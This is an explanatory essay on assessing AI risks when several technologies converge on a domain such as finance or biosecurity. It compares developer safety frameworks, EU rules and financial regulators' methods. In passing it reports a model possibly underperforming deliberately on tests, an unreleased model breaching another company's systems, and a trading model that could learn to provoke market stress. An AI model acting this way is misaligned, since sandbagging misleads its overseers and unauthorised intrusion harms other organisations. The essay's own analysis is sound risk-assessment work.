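# Assessing AI risks when several technologies converge on one social domain

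## What it means for technologies to converge on one part of social life

A biofoundry is an automated laboratory in which software helps to design biological material, such as a stretch of DNA, and robots build and test the designs. Combining biology, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) in this way can speed up the work. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, an AI-driven system engineered proteins three to six times faster than the university's researchers, according to the OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in that intergovernmental organisation's outlook on science and technology policy.

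Technologies converge when they are combined to do something none does alone. A social domain is a sphere of life with its own functions and institutions, such as public health, policing or finance. Technologies converge on a domain when together they affect it, whatever industry each came from. The biofoundry, for example, matters to public health because faster protein engineering can shorten the search for a drug, but can also worry people who work on biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or accidental outbreaks). The OECD accordingly treats the trade-off between open science and security as a central policy problem for AI-enabled biology.

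Assessing an AI model by itself can show what it does and how it fails, but it misses harms that depend on what else is in use around the model. An assessor can still start from the technology and work outwards to its possible harms (a technology-organized assessment), or start from the social domain and ask which technologies could together harm it (a domain-organized assessment).

Convergence can mean a product or a process. The product sense is older. The term spread in the early 2000s as a name for combinations of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology, and the OECD gives brain-computer interfaces and quantum-enhanced biosensors as present-day examples. As a process, convergence is the integration of disciplines, tools and groups of people. Sometimes the technologies co-evolve, each advancing the other, as when better computer hardware makes AI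 more powerful, and sometimes they fuse and create a new field of research.

The difference matters for risk because a process, unlike a product, often gives regulators nothing specific to approve, modify or ban. Separate regulatory regimes already cover research in AI-enabled synthetic biology, the use of AI in that research, and the safety of what it produces. Officials in each regime could do their jobs properly without anyone examining the combination.

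### Measuring what a combination adds

Some invented numbers make the idea of a combined risk more exact. Suppose we know the yearly probability of a harmful event in some domain for places that have neither of two technologies, only one of them, or both.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1% | 3% |
| With A | 2% | 12% |

A alone raises the risk from 1% to 2%, and B alone raises it from 1% to 3%. Adding these increases to the starting risk gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4% where both are present. Multiplying, since A doubles the risk and B triples it, gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6%. The actual figure is 12%, an increase of 11 points. Adding accounts for 3 of those points and multiplying for 5, so both rules miss more than half of the increase.

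Each rule fits a different way for the harm to come about. Adding suits technologies that open separate routes to the same event. (Strictly, if the routes are independent, the chances of avoiding harm multiply, which gives 3.98%, close enough to 4%.) Multiplying suits an event that needs two steps in a row. If each step succeeds 10% of the time, the event has a 1% chance. If A raises the first step's chance to 20% and B raises the second's to 30%, the event's chance becomes 6%. A figure of 12% means that neither rule fits and that A and B are affecting each other.

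The interaction effect is the difference between the combined risk and the risk we would expect from adding up the effects of each technology alone. Here it is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. Whether we add or multiply the separate effects can change the conclusion. If the combined risk had been 5%, adding would give a harmful interaction of one point, while multiplying would give less risk than expected. We therefore learn little from a claim that two technologies "interact" unless we know which rule it uses. The case for adding is that it gives the number of extra events: in 100 such places over a year, we would expect about 12 events instead of the 4 expected from the separate effects.

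The same table shows why a technology can look harmless when assessed on its own. Without B, A adds one percentage point of risk. But where B is already in use, removing A lowers the risk from 12% to 3%, a reduction of nine points. Removing B instead lowers it from 12% to 2%, a reduction of ten. These reductions sum to 19 points, although the two technologies together added only 11, because both reductions include the interaction effect of 8 points. Neither technology produces that effect alone, so any division of it between their makers will be somewhat arbitrary.

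In practice, the bottom-right cell is the hardest to fill because A and B may each have a track record, but the combination is often too new to have one. One way to try to fill it is to use cross-impact methods, in which experts judge how each development would change the likelihood of others.

### Three ways an interaction can arise

One technology can remove the bottleneck on another. Suppose a laboratory can design ten candidate molecules a week and test ten. Software that designs a hundred a week would not increase the number tested, because the lab could still test only ten. Robots that can test a hundred would not increase it either, because there would be only ten designs. Using both would increase it tenfold. Separate studies of the software and the robots would each correctly find no effect from that technology alone, but they would miss the effect of combining them.

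Working out a protein's structure was a slow and expensive bottleneck of this sort until programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structure from the protein's amino acid sequence. Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. The OECD finds a serious shortage of people who combine knowledge of AI, automation and molecular biology, and training programmes still mostly teach one discipline at a time. An assessor who hears that AI has removed a bottleneck should therefore ask what now limits the pace. If the answer is a shortage of skilled people, risk may increase much less than the automated step has sped up.

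One technology can also defeat the safeguard on another. Suppose a bank identifies telephone customers by their voices. Few impostors get through as long as voices are hard to imitate. Voice-cloning software can't be used to get into bank accounts this way in a country where no bank accepts a voice as proof of identity. But if the software is available where this bank operates, every customer whose voice has been recorded is exposed. The weakness is the bank's assumption that outsiders can't imitate its customers, so the bank can fix it by changing the identity check, without anyone restricting the software.

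Both technologies may also fail from a common cause. Suppose a city's ambulance service uses computerised dispatch, with telephones as the fallback, and each fails on 1% of nights. If the failures are independent, both are down on one night in 10,000. Now suppose the city has moved the telephones onto the same data network as the dispatch system, and outages on that network cause half of each system's failures. Both are then down on about one night in 200, fifty times as often, although neither system has become less reliable by itself. Neither system affects the other, and an engineer could test each one separately for years without finding the problem, because it comes from the network they share.

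I would not treat these as a complete list, a reader might object, and there is good reason for the objection.

*Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix to a 1969 report on technology assessment by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, describes cases that fit none of the three. Some harms come from crowding, as when many drivers, each harmless alone, together cause a traffic jam. Others come from thresholds. A lake may absorb pollution with little change up to a certain load and then deteriorate quickly, so two factories can together ruin it even if each stays under that load.

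### Where the two starting points come from

The current vocabulary of convergence goes back to a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held in December 2001. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited its report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), whose subtitle lists four fields, soon shortened to NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The contributors began with these fields and imagined how they could improve human abilities, including through direct links between brains and machines that would change factory work and secure military superiority.

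The European Commission responded by convening a group of 25 experts, which worked from December 2003 to July 2004 with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) defines its subject as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". On this definition, somebody has to choose the goal, and the group wanted Europe to choose it openly. It proposed many research programmes, each built around a problem such as treating obesity, rather than a single agenda like the American one. To find topics that would matter however Europe developed, the group wrote four scenarios for 2020. Health, education and infrastructure were priorities in all four, and environment and energy were further areas of lasting interest. All of these are social domains, although the group did not use that term.

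The Americans put more emphasis on technology as a starting point and the Europeans on society, but the American report also had a goal, stated in its title. Nordmann described the European method as "not top-down". It would begin with scientific interest and technical expertise and work outwards, in collaboration with social scientists and the people affected. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of an EU project on the subject, observers later saw the European approach as the official EU line on converging technologies, and it inspired further research, though some Commission staff promoted ideas that had little to do with it.

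The common goal in Nordmann's definition is a problem for the study of risk. The group was mainly writing about opportunities, and people who build something useful together normally share an aim. But technologies can combine to cause harm without one. In the example above, the bank and the makers of the voice-cloning software had no common purpose, and the damage came from the combined effect of their work in one area. The 1969 panel had already allowed for this when it asked for a framework that could include activities that were "perhaps functionally unrelated" but contributed to the same effects.

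That panel belonged to an older tradition, technology assessment, which studies a technology's wider social consequences, especially unintended and delayed ones. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives introduced the term in 1965. The National Academies panel noted that an assessor could begin from a technology, society, the environment, the individual, or some mixture of these. Beginning from society meant choosing a system such as housing, transportation or education and asking how various technologies might affect it, including through their effects on one another. The panel thought that studies of single technologies could never explore these joint effects adequately unless something linked the studies. But it also thought that a study beginning from society may overlook a new technology and may struggle to separate the effects of technology from those of social trends. It concluded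 that a blend of approaches was necessary.

By 1976 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had drawn this distinction. *How Can the Impacts of New Medical Technologies Be Assessed?* contrasts "technology-driven" assessments with "problem-driven" ones, which other writers call technology-initiated and problem-initiated. It uses lung cancer as an example. Assessors who start from a new treatment measure its effects, while those who start from the disease can compare treatments and also consider cleaner air or a ban on cigarettes, which a study of a medical device would not cover.

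Martin Jones of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, saw "nothing to gain" methodologically from the distinction. In *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (1972), he argued that tracing secondary effects is much the same whether the initial change is cable television or a new health insurance programme. As an example, he traced 11 later effects of a proposal to raise the mandatory retirement age in the federal civil service from 70 to 75, giving each a probability, direction, strength and date. He added that a realistic version might need 50 or 100 effects, or more.

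Jones's point holds for studies that trace one cause to its many consequences, since the procedure is much the same whether the cause is a technology or a social programme. But the panel's society-first studies start from one part of life and trace back to all the technologies that affect it. In the invented table, an analyst who follows A outwards using Jones's method may reach the 12% if B happens to turn up among the other influences, and Jones did want scenarios to include factors that reinforce or dampen each effect. An analyst who starts from the domain has to list A and B together from the beginning.

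## Organizing an assessment by technology or by affected domain

Risk managers in industries such as finance and aviation usually split an assessment into identifying risks, analysing how they come about, and deciding which ones are acceptable. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that AI developers could borrow for these steps. One is scenario analysis, in which assessors imagine a future and work forwards to its risks. Another is the fishbone method, in which they start from a harm and work backwards by repeatedly asking how it might occur.

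Assessments of AI organized by technology mostly work forwards from a system to its possible effects, while those organized by domain mostly work backwards from possible harms to their causes. The direction may matter less than who does the assessment. A company testing its own model and a central bank monitoring its markets have different information and can act on their findings in different ways.

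### Starting from a model

The best-developed technology-organized assessments of AI are those that developers run on their own new models. Many developers have published safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards.

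Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff work out the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then set the threshold at the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Before releasing a new frontier model, they test how close it comes to the threshold, trying to give it the tools and extra computing power that other people would probably add. Because a model can improve between full assessments, Google also sets a lower alert level, meant to give warning before the model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring users or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. It then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it.

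The assessment produces a report and a decision to release or hold back the model. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the company's threat modelling, its own tests, tests by outsiders, and whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

Developers revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own thresholds, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) described the first as still the foundation of its approach.

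| Developer | Framework | Dangers with thresholds or tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
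| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control (with harmful manipulation listed, but no tiers yet) |

Axios reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It gave this rating because, according to its *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step,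 given the right tools and access. The rating requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

The person who accepts the risk usually works for the company that created it. At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, receive the report afterwards. They must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway.

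Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, consider this acceptance step probably the hardest in the process, because it takes moral as well as technical judgement. On their reading of the EU's AI Act, a company's engineers and managers should not make the moral part of the decision alone, but should find out what society considers acceptable.

Developers also have to choose a baseline, which affects how much of any interaction effect they see. OpenAI defines its middle tier for biological and chemical threats by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the model is technology A in the invented table, an assessor may report its contribution as one percentage point without B or nine with B. An assessor who compares an older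 world without either technology to today's world with both would get eleven, two of which B would have added without the model. All three figures are arithmetically correct, so anyone comparing two companies' results needs to know which baseline each used.

Google also considers what other publicly available models can do. If they are about as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, releasing one more probably adds little risk. But ten developers could each be right about this while their models together made the harm much more likely. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

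### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act adds a public authority to this procedure. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

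The Code's chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for others. They then analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable against criteria they set in advance, add safeguards, and send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. The sources of risk they should consider include the tools a model can use and its interactions with other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

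OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary that the Code requires. It sorts abilities into three tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has no such tiers for manipulation. OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence campaigns, are best handled by monitoring how people use a model after release. That seems largely right, since the danger of an influence campaign depends on its audience and the channels it can use, which are not properties of the model. But if so, manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks, does not suit an assessment built around testing models before release.

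### Starting from the financial system

Financial authorities were assessing their domain long before they had to think about AI. They aim for financial stability, meaning that the system can keep providing services people depend on, such as payments, loans and insurance, even when something goes badly wrong. Assessors therefore ask what could interrupt those services, and AI is one possible cause alongside debt, computer outages and panicking investors.

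The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the G20 and other economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. The report identified four weaknesses that AI could worsen: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets in which participants move together, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or oversight within firms. Cloud computing is central to the first. A bank that adopts AI often needs specialised chips, rented computing power and a ready-made model, and only a few companies supply each. The bank can switch off a chatbot without much harm, but it may not be able to move quickly to another cloud provider.

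The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority measured this dependence in a survey of 118 firms, published in November 2024. Of those firms, 75% already used AI. The three most common cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most common model providers made up 44% of the model providers. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it.

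The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, used evidence like this in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025). The committee was concerned that many lenders might rely on the same few models and so misjudge the same risks at the same time. In markets, trading systems with similar designs might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It thought the failure of a shared supplier or AI-assisted cyberattacks could cause similar disruption.

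Suppose an assessor starts with a sudden collapse in government bond prices and works backwards to its possible causes. The sellers might be funds whose models learned from the same data. The trading firms that would normally buy might run their software on one cloud service, which could fail that afternoon. Staff might still be able to trade by hand, but only if their firms have kept enough people who know how. The assessor therefore considers automated trading, cloud dependence and staffing together, though none of these questions concerns how capable an AI model is. An assessor who tested only the trading model would have no reason to ask about the cloud contract of the firm on the other side of the trade.

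Starting from the domain can also reveal risks that don't depend on how anyone uses AI. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the same committee discussed industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with roughly half coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. If AI companies earned less than investors expected, lenders could lose money even if every model worked perfectly.

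These assessments lead to recommendations, new rules and closer supervision. Who can act on them depends on the country. The FSB can only coordinate its members. The Financial Policy Committee can make recommendations to the UK's financial regulators and, on some matters, give them binding directions. Since January 2025, UK regulators have also been able to directly oversee suppliers that are not financial firms, such as cloud companies, but only after the Treasury has designated them as critical. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 such suppliers under a similar law, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

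Identifying a combined risk does not ensure that anyone deals with it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It noted that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers a year after gaining the power to do so, and it called for stress tests designed around AI. The FSB had reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data. The domain approach had therefore described the right combination by 2024, but without good measurements of how large the risk was.

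### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act lists eight areas in which it treats certain uses of AI as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A separate rule covers AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, machinery and lifts.

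The assessment starts with a system's intended purpose. A provider whose system falls into a listed use must identify its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most listed uses, the provider carries out the final check itself and registers the system in an EU database. Public bodies and some private users, including banks that score customers' creditworthiness, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. National authorities can inspect systems and order them off the market. A provider can argue that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasoning.

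Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

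The Act's list goes only part of the way toward a domain-organized assessment. It begins with areas such as employment and policing, but it covers only AI, one system at a time. The provider's duty also extends only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the technical information it supplies. A risk that arises because several banks' systems run on the same cloud service would largely fall outside that duty.

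In finance, for example, the list includes AI that scores creditworthiness and AI that prices life and health insurance, but not AI that trades securities. This makes sense for a law that mainly protects individuals' safety and rights. A central banker would choose differently, because a thousand trading systems selling at once could endanger the financial system, unlike one unfair loan refusal.

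### Two meanings of "domain"

The word "domain" causes some confusion here because many lists of AI risks use it to mean a type of harm. The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a widely used example. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, it has one scheme that sorts risks by cause and another that sorts them by domain. Its seven domains include misinformation, discrimination and toxicity, and privacy and security. Google likewise calls cyberattacks and harmful manipulation "risk domains".

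These categories classify risks differently from social domains such as finance or public health. Suppose a faked video of a bank's chief executive causes customers to withdraw their money. The repository would probably classify this as misinformation or malicious use. A central bank would treat it as a bank run and want to know how fast customers can move money with their phones and whether the bank has enough cash. A company could thoroughly assess all seven of the repository's domains without asking those questions, so a company that says it assessed every domain may still have organized its assessment purely by technology.

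### What model assessments tend to miss

Google accepts the risk from any model that stays below all its thresholds, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is reasonable when the model's ability is the main limit on harm, but less reassuring when the ability is common and the danger comes from what the model interacts with outside the laboratory.

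The bank that identified customers by their voices is an example. An unremarkable voice-cloning model can defeat the bank's identity check, and testers looking for help with weapons or large cyberattacks would be unlikely to catch it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Thieves who took $2,000 from each of a million accounts over a year would steal $2 billion, but perhaps never in what looked like a single incident. The definition is not limited to such incidents, so OpenAI could decide that a slow accumulation also counts. It would still have to notice the thefts, though, and the banks would have the records.

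Developers have started to deal with parts of this problem. Google tests models together with the tools that people might add to them. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. It updates its report if integrating the model into other OpenAI systems materially increases the risk. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI goes further, because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access the system has to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross the threshold because a company changes how it uses the model, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

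OpenAI now seems to be moving the same way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to change its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate.

A sceptic might doubt that more of this kind of work could fully close the gap, partly because a developer usually learns little about where its customers use a model. It can't see a bank's fallback plans or a hospital's staffing, and the customer has no obligation to share them. If anyone can download the model, the developer may not even know who has it. Developers can test a model against many imagined settings, but they choose those settings without much information about which ones exist.

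Developers cannot test every combination of technologies. A domain with 20 technologies in use has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the risk from each may depend on who uses them and how. Developers have to choose a few to test, and knowledge of the domain would help them choose well. This is one argument for using assessments by technology and by domain to inform each other, as the 1969 panel recommended, instead of running them separately.

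### What domain assessments tend to miss

A domain authority has the opposite difficulty, since it sees its own sector in detail but little of the others. Suppose ten sectors each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If each uses a different model and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more sectors fail in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If all ten rely on the same model and fail only when it does, the chance that they all fail in the same year is 1%.

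Each sector's regulator would calculate the same 1% risk whether the ten sectors used separate models or shared one. It could not tell from its own records which was the case, and it might reasonably decide that a 1% risk was tolerable. But ten simultaneous failures could be far worse than ten separate ones, because hospitals normally count on working telephones, power and payments during an emergency, and engineers who could help one sector would be busy in all of them. Somebody has to compare suppliers across sectors to find the shared model. The UK's regime for critical suppliers does this for financial firms, but it was not designed to check whether hospitals use the same supplier.

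The developer has an advantage here because it knows that the same model serves all ten. A single test before release may also reveal a flaw that regulators would otherwise discover only after it had caused trouble. Frontier developers can examine and adjust a model's weights and training, which a financial supervisor normally cannot do.

Some harms are not clearly the responsibility of any one authority. Loss of control over an AI system is one of the four risks named in the Code of Practice, yet it is hard to say which ministry or sector regulator would have been responsible for looking for it. The same is true of gradual changes, such as people trusting photographs and recordings less. Courts, newspapers and insurers would each bear part of the harm, and each might see its part as too small to act on. The 1969 panel also warned that studies beginning from society can overlook new technologies.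 Regulators tend to look for threats that resemble past ones, and a new ability may not have caused any losses in their sector yet.

### Does convergence defeat domain-specific governance?

In *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (2024), Dirk Helbing and Marcello Ienca argue that convergence has made domain-specific governance increasingly ineffective. They call for international rules covering converging technologies as a whole.

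Existing rules are poorly suited to converging technologies for three reasons. First, most technology policies cover either one area of use, such as medical devices, or one technology, as the AI Act does, while converging technologies combine several systems and affect many areas at once. Second, legal categories of risk are too narrow. Regulators mostly test nanomaterials (materials with components smaller than about 100 nanometres) for toxicity, without adequate standards for how the particles clump together or interact with radiation over long periods. They check whether a brain implant causes infection or bleeding, but not whether it changes the patient's experience or sense of identity. Third, the binding rules are national or, at most, European, while the effects of the technologies can be global.

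The nanomaterials case is the most convincing because it describes an interaction effect that the standard test cannot detect. A particle could pass the test and the radiation could be harmless by itself, but nobody would have tested the two together. Helbing and Ienca propose broadening the definition of toxicity to include interactions, and an existing regulator could adopt that definition now. The failure therefore seems to come from what the regulator tests for, not necessarily from its responsibility for a single domain.

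Their argument also mixes up two meanings of "domain", which differ from the two above. When they write that controls on separate domains will fail because technologies cross them, their examples are nanotechnology, biology, chemistry, physics and information technology, which are fields of science. They are discussing export control, in which governments keep lists of goods with both civilian and military uses. A list of dangerous chemicals may well not cover a device that combines chemistry with software, but it does not follow that a health or financial regulator will fail too. The more fields a technology combines, the more useful it may be to have an authority that starts from the effect on patients or banks, whichever field the cause came from.

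The evidence is also limited. Helbing and Ienca conducted a rapid review of the literature, starting from 298 review papers, and illustrated their claims with examples. They did not compare domains with and without specialised regulators, or count the harms that such regulators had missed or prevented. They even recommend the regulation of medical technologies, which is itself domain-specific, as a model that could inform the governance of converging technologies.

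The main defence of domain authorities is that they already hold the data and the legal powers. For example, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators could demand trading records, and their joint report that September traced the fall to how one large automated sale of futures contracts interacted with other automated traders in an already nervous market. No single program had obviously malfunctioned. The regulators then limited how far the price of an individual share could move within a few minutes, which did not require them to regulate trading software in general or agree on a definition of it.

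The AI Act relies on the same advantage. It makes national financial supervisors responsible for enforcing its high-risk rules on the banks they already oversee, because they have inspectors and know the firms. Helbing and Ienca suggest considering a new international body for converging technologies, but it would start without inspectors or knowledge of the firms. Governments would also need to agree on its powers, and Helbing and Ienca themselves write that existing international bodies have failed to solve most of these problems.

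This reply answers their third reason less well than the others. The American regulators in 2010 had authority over the exchanges where the crash happened. But a financial supervisor in a small country cannot demand records from a foreign AI developer that has no direct contract with its banks, and it has little chance of persuading the developer to change a model. Designating suppliers as critical helps when they have a legal presence or an important market in the country, as the large cloud companies do in the EU. If anyone can download a model from abroad, a supervisor may only be able to change how its own banks use it.

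## AI and biotechnology, assessed both ways

Since 2018, several groups have assessed the risk that someone will use new biological techniques to deliberately cause disease. Some started from a technology, and others from the weapon or the system of people and tools around it. Because they all assessed roughly the same risk, comparing their results gives some idea of how much the starting point matters.

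### Rating what synthetic biology makes possible

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods, such as standard parts, computer models and repeated prototyping, to living things. The US Department of Defense asked which uses of it should worry those who defend against biological attack. A committee of 13 experts answered in the National Academies' 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

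The committee was asked about a technology, but it rated capabilities, meaning things an attacker might be able to do. It reasoned that a technology does no harm by itself and that a worrying capability generally requires several technologies. Each capability on its list was therefore already a combination, at least of techniques within biology. The committee judged each one on four factors.

| Factor | What the committee considered | Concern is higher when |
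|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use, speed of development, remaining barriers, synergy with other technologies | The tools are easy to use and improving quickly |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, scale of casualties, predictability | The result would be harmful and reliable |
| Requirements of actors | Expertise, resources, size of organisation | A small group could manage it |
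| Potential for mitigation | Preventing, recognising and tracing an attack; managing its consequences | Defenders could do little |

The committee rated the capabilities through discussion. For each factor, it placed one capability on a line from low to high, placed the next relative to it, and continued until all of them were on the line. It drew a wide bar where it was uncertain or where a capability covered very different cases. One capability, re-creating known disease-causing organisms, had such a wide bar on some factors that the committee split it into viruses and bacteria. The two ended up near opposite ends of the final ranking, so a single rating would have been badly wrong for both.

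The Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018), a biodefence newsletter's account of the study, describes a capability for which the level of concern differed between factors. The capability depends on the microbiome, the community of microbes that live in and on the human body. The committee had medium-high concern about the usability of the technology and high concern about the potential for mitigation. It was less concerned about the other two factors, because introduced microbes tend not to persist and an attacker would need a lot of expertise.

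The committee then ranked all twelve capabilities overall, guided by the four ratings but without calculating a score from them. Two of the top three ranked there because the technology was already usable, and the third because its novelty would challenge existing defences. The use of engineered genes that spread through a human population by inheritance ranked last because an attacker would have to wait for generations.

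The committee had good reason not to add up the ratings. Suppose someone scores the first two factors from 0 to 5. A capability that is very easy to use but useless as a weapon gets 5 and 0, while one that is moderate on both gets 3 and 2. Both add up to 5, although the first poses no threat. Multiplying gives 0 and 6, which makes more sense. The committee noted that its factors depend on one another, which makes a simple additive model hard to justify, and that a multiplicative model might work better but would be much more complex. It left that work to later users of the framework.

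Interactions with other technologies enter the ratings mainly through "synergy", which is one of four elements within one of four factors. Since the committee did not score the elements separately, readers cannot tell how much synergy contributed to a rating of "medium-high", if anything. A separate chapter covers five technologies from outside synthetic biology that might help an attacker overcome the remaining barriers: gene therapy, nanotechnology, automation, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and health informatics. The committee thought progress in these could raise its level of concern significantly but did not estimate by how much. AI has no entry of its own, but machine learning comes up under automation and health informatics.

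A relative ranking can also fail to show a change that affects everything on it. If a general-purpose AI system made all twelve capabilities somewhat easier, their order would stay the same. The committee expected the scale to need stretching if a much more worrying capability appeared, but a rise shared by the whole list would not stand out in that way.

The National Academies committee had no intelligence on who might want to carry out an attack, so it could not estimate the likelihood of one, and it avoided the word "risk" for its results. It also left out attacks on crops, animals and the environment, and did not weigh benefits against concerns.

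### The framework six years later

DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024) reassessed the framework in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*. Imperiale had chaired the 2018 committee and DiEuliis had been a member. The three concluded that the framework is probably sufficient for new techniques applied to conventional biological agents, but may be of limited use when a technology doesn't involve such agents and threatens the economy or national security more broadly.

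DiEuliis and colleagues first tested the framework on the microbiome. In 2018 the committee had named poor understanding of the microbiome as the main bottleneck. Research had since removed several obstacles, and US regulators had approved two microbiome treatments. But the effects of most such treatments last two weeks at best, and patients need high, consistent doses. The researchers therefore thought that the technology might now count as more usable, while the barrier to using it as a weapon could remain. The framework worked here because it assesses these factors separately, so one judgement could change without the other.

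It fitted biohybrid materials less well. These combine living and non-living components, as in concrete that microbes help to repair. The only serious harms DiEuliis and colleagues could see from such building materials came from the theft of trade secrets and data, which the factor "usability as a weapon" does not obviously cover. They also thought that soft robots driven by living muscle cells might bring unanticipated risks unlike conventional biosecurity risks.

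For their third case, generative AI, they reviewed other groups' concerns and frameworks but did not rate AI on the four factors, so the article is better evidence about new materials than about AI. They also criticized existing frameworks for not always drawing on experts in AI algorithms or biological data. Two of the article's authors had helped to write the framework they were judging, and no independent group repeated the ratings.

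The framework was found to omit economic losses. Adding them would fix that, but the framework would still not estimate the effects that two technologies have only in combination.

### Starting from biological weapons

*Bio Plus X*, by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), works in the other direction. It starts from biological weapons and the treaties and controls that exist to prevent them, then examines how advances in biology, combined with AI, robotics or additive manufacturing, could change the development, production or use of such weapons. This is close to a domain-organized assessment, though the domain is arms control. A health ministry would have started from disease in general, including natural outbreaks, and would have included its hospital capacity in the assessment.

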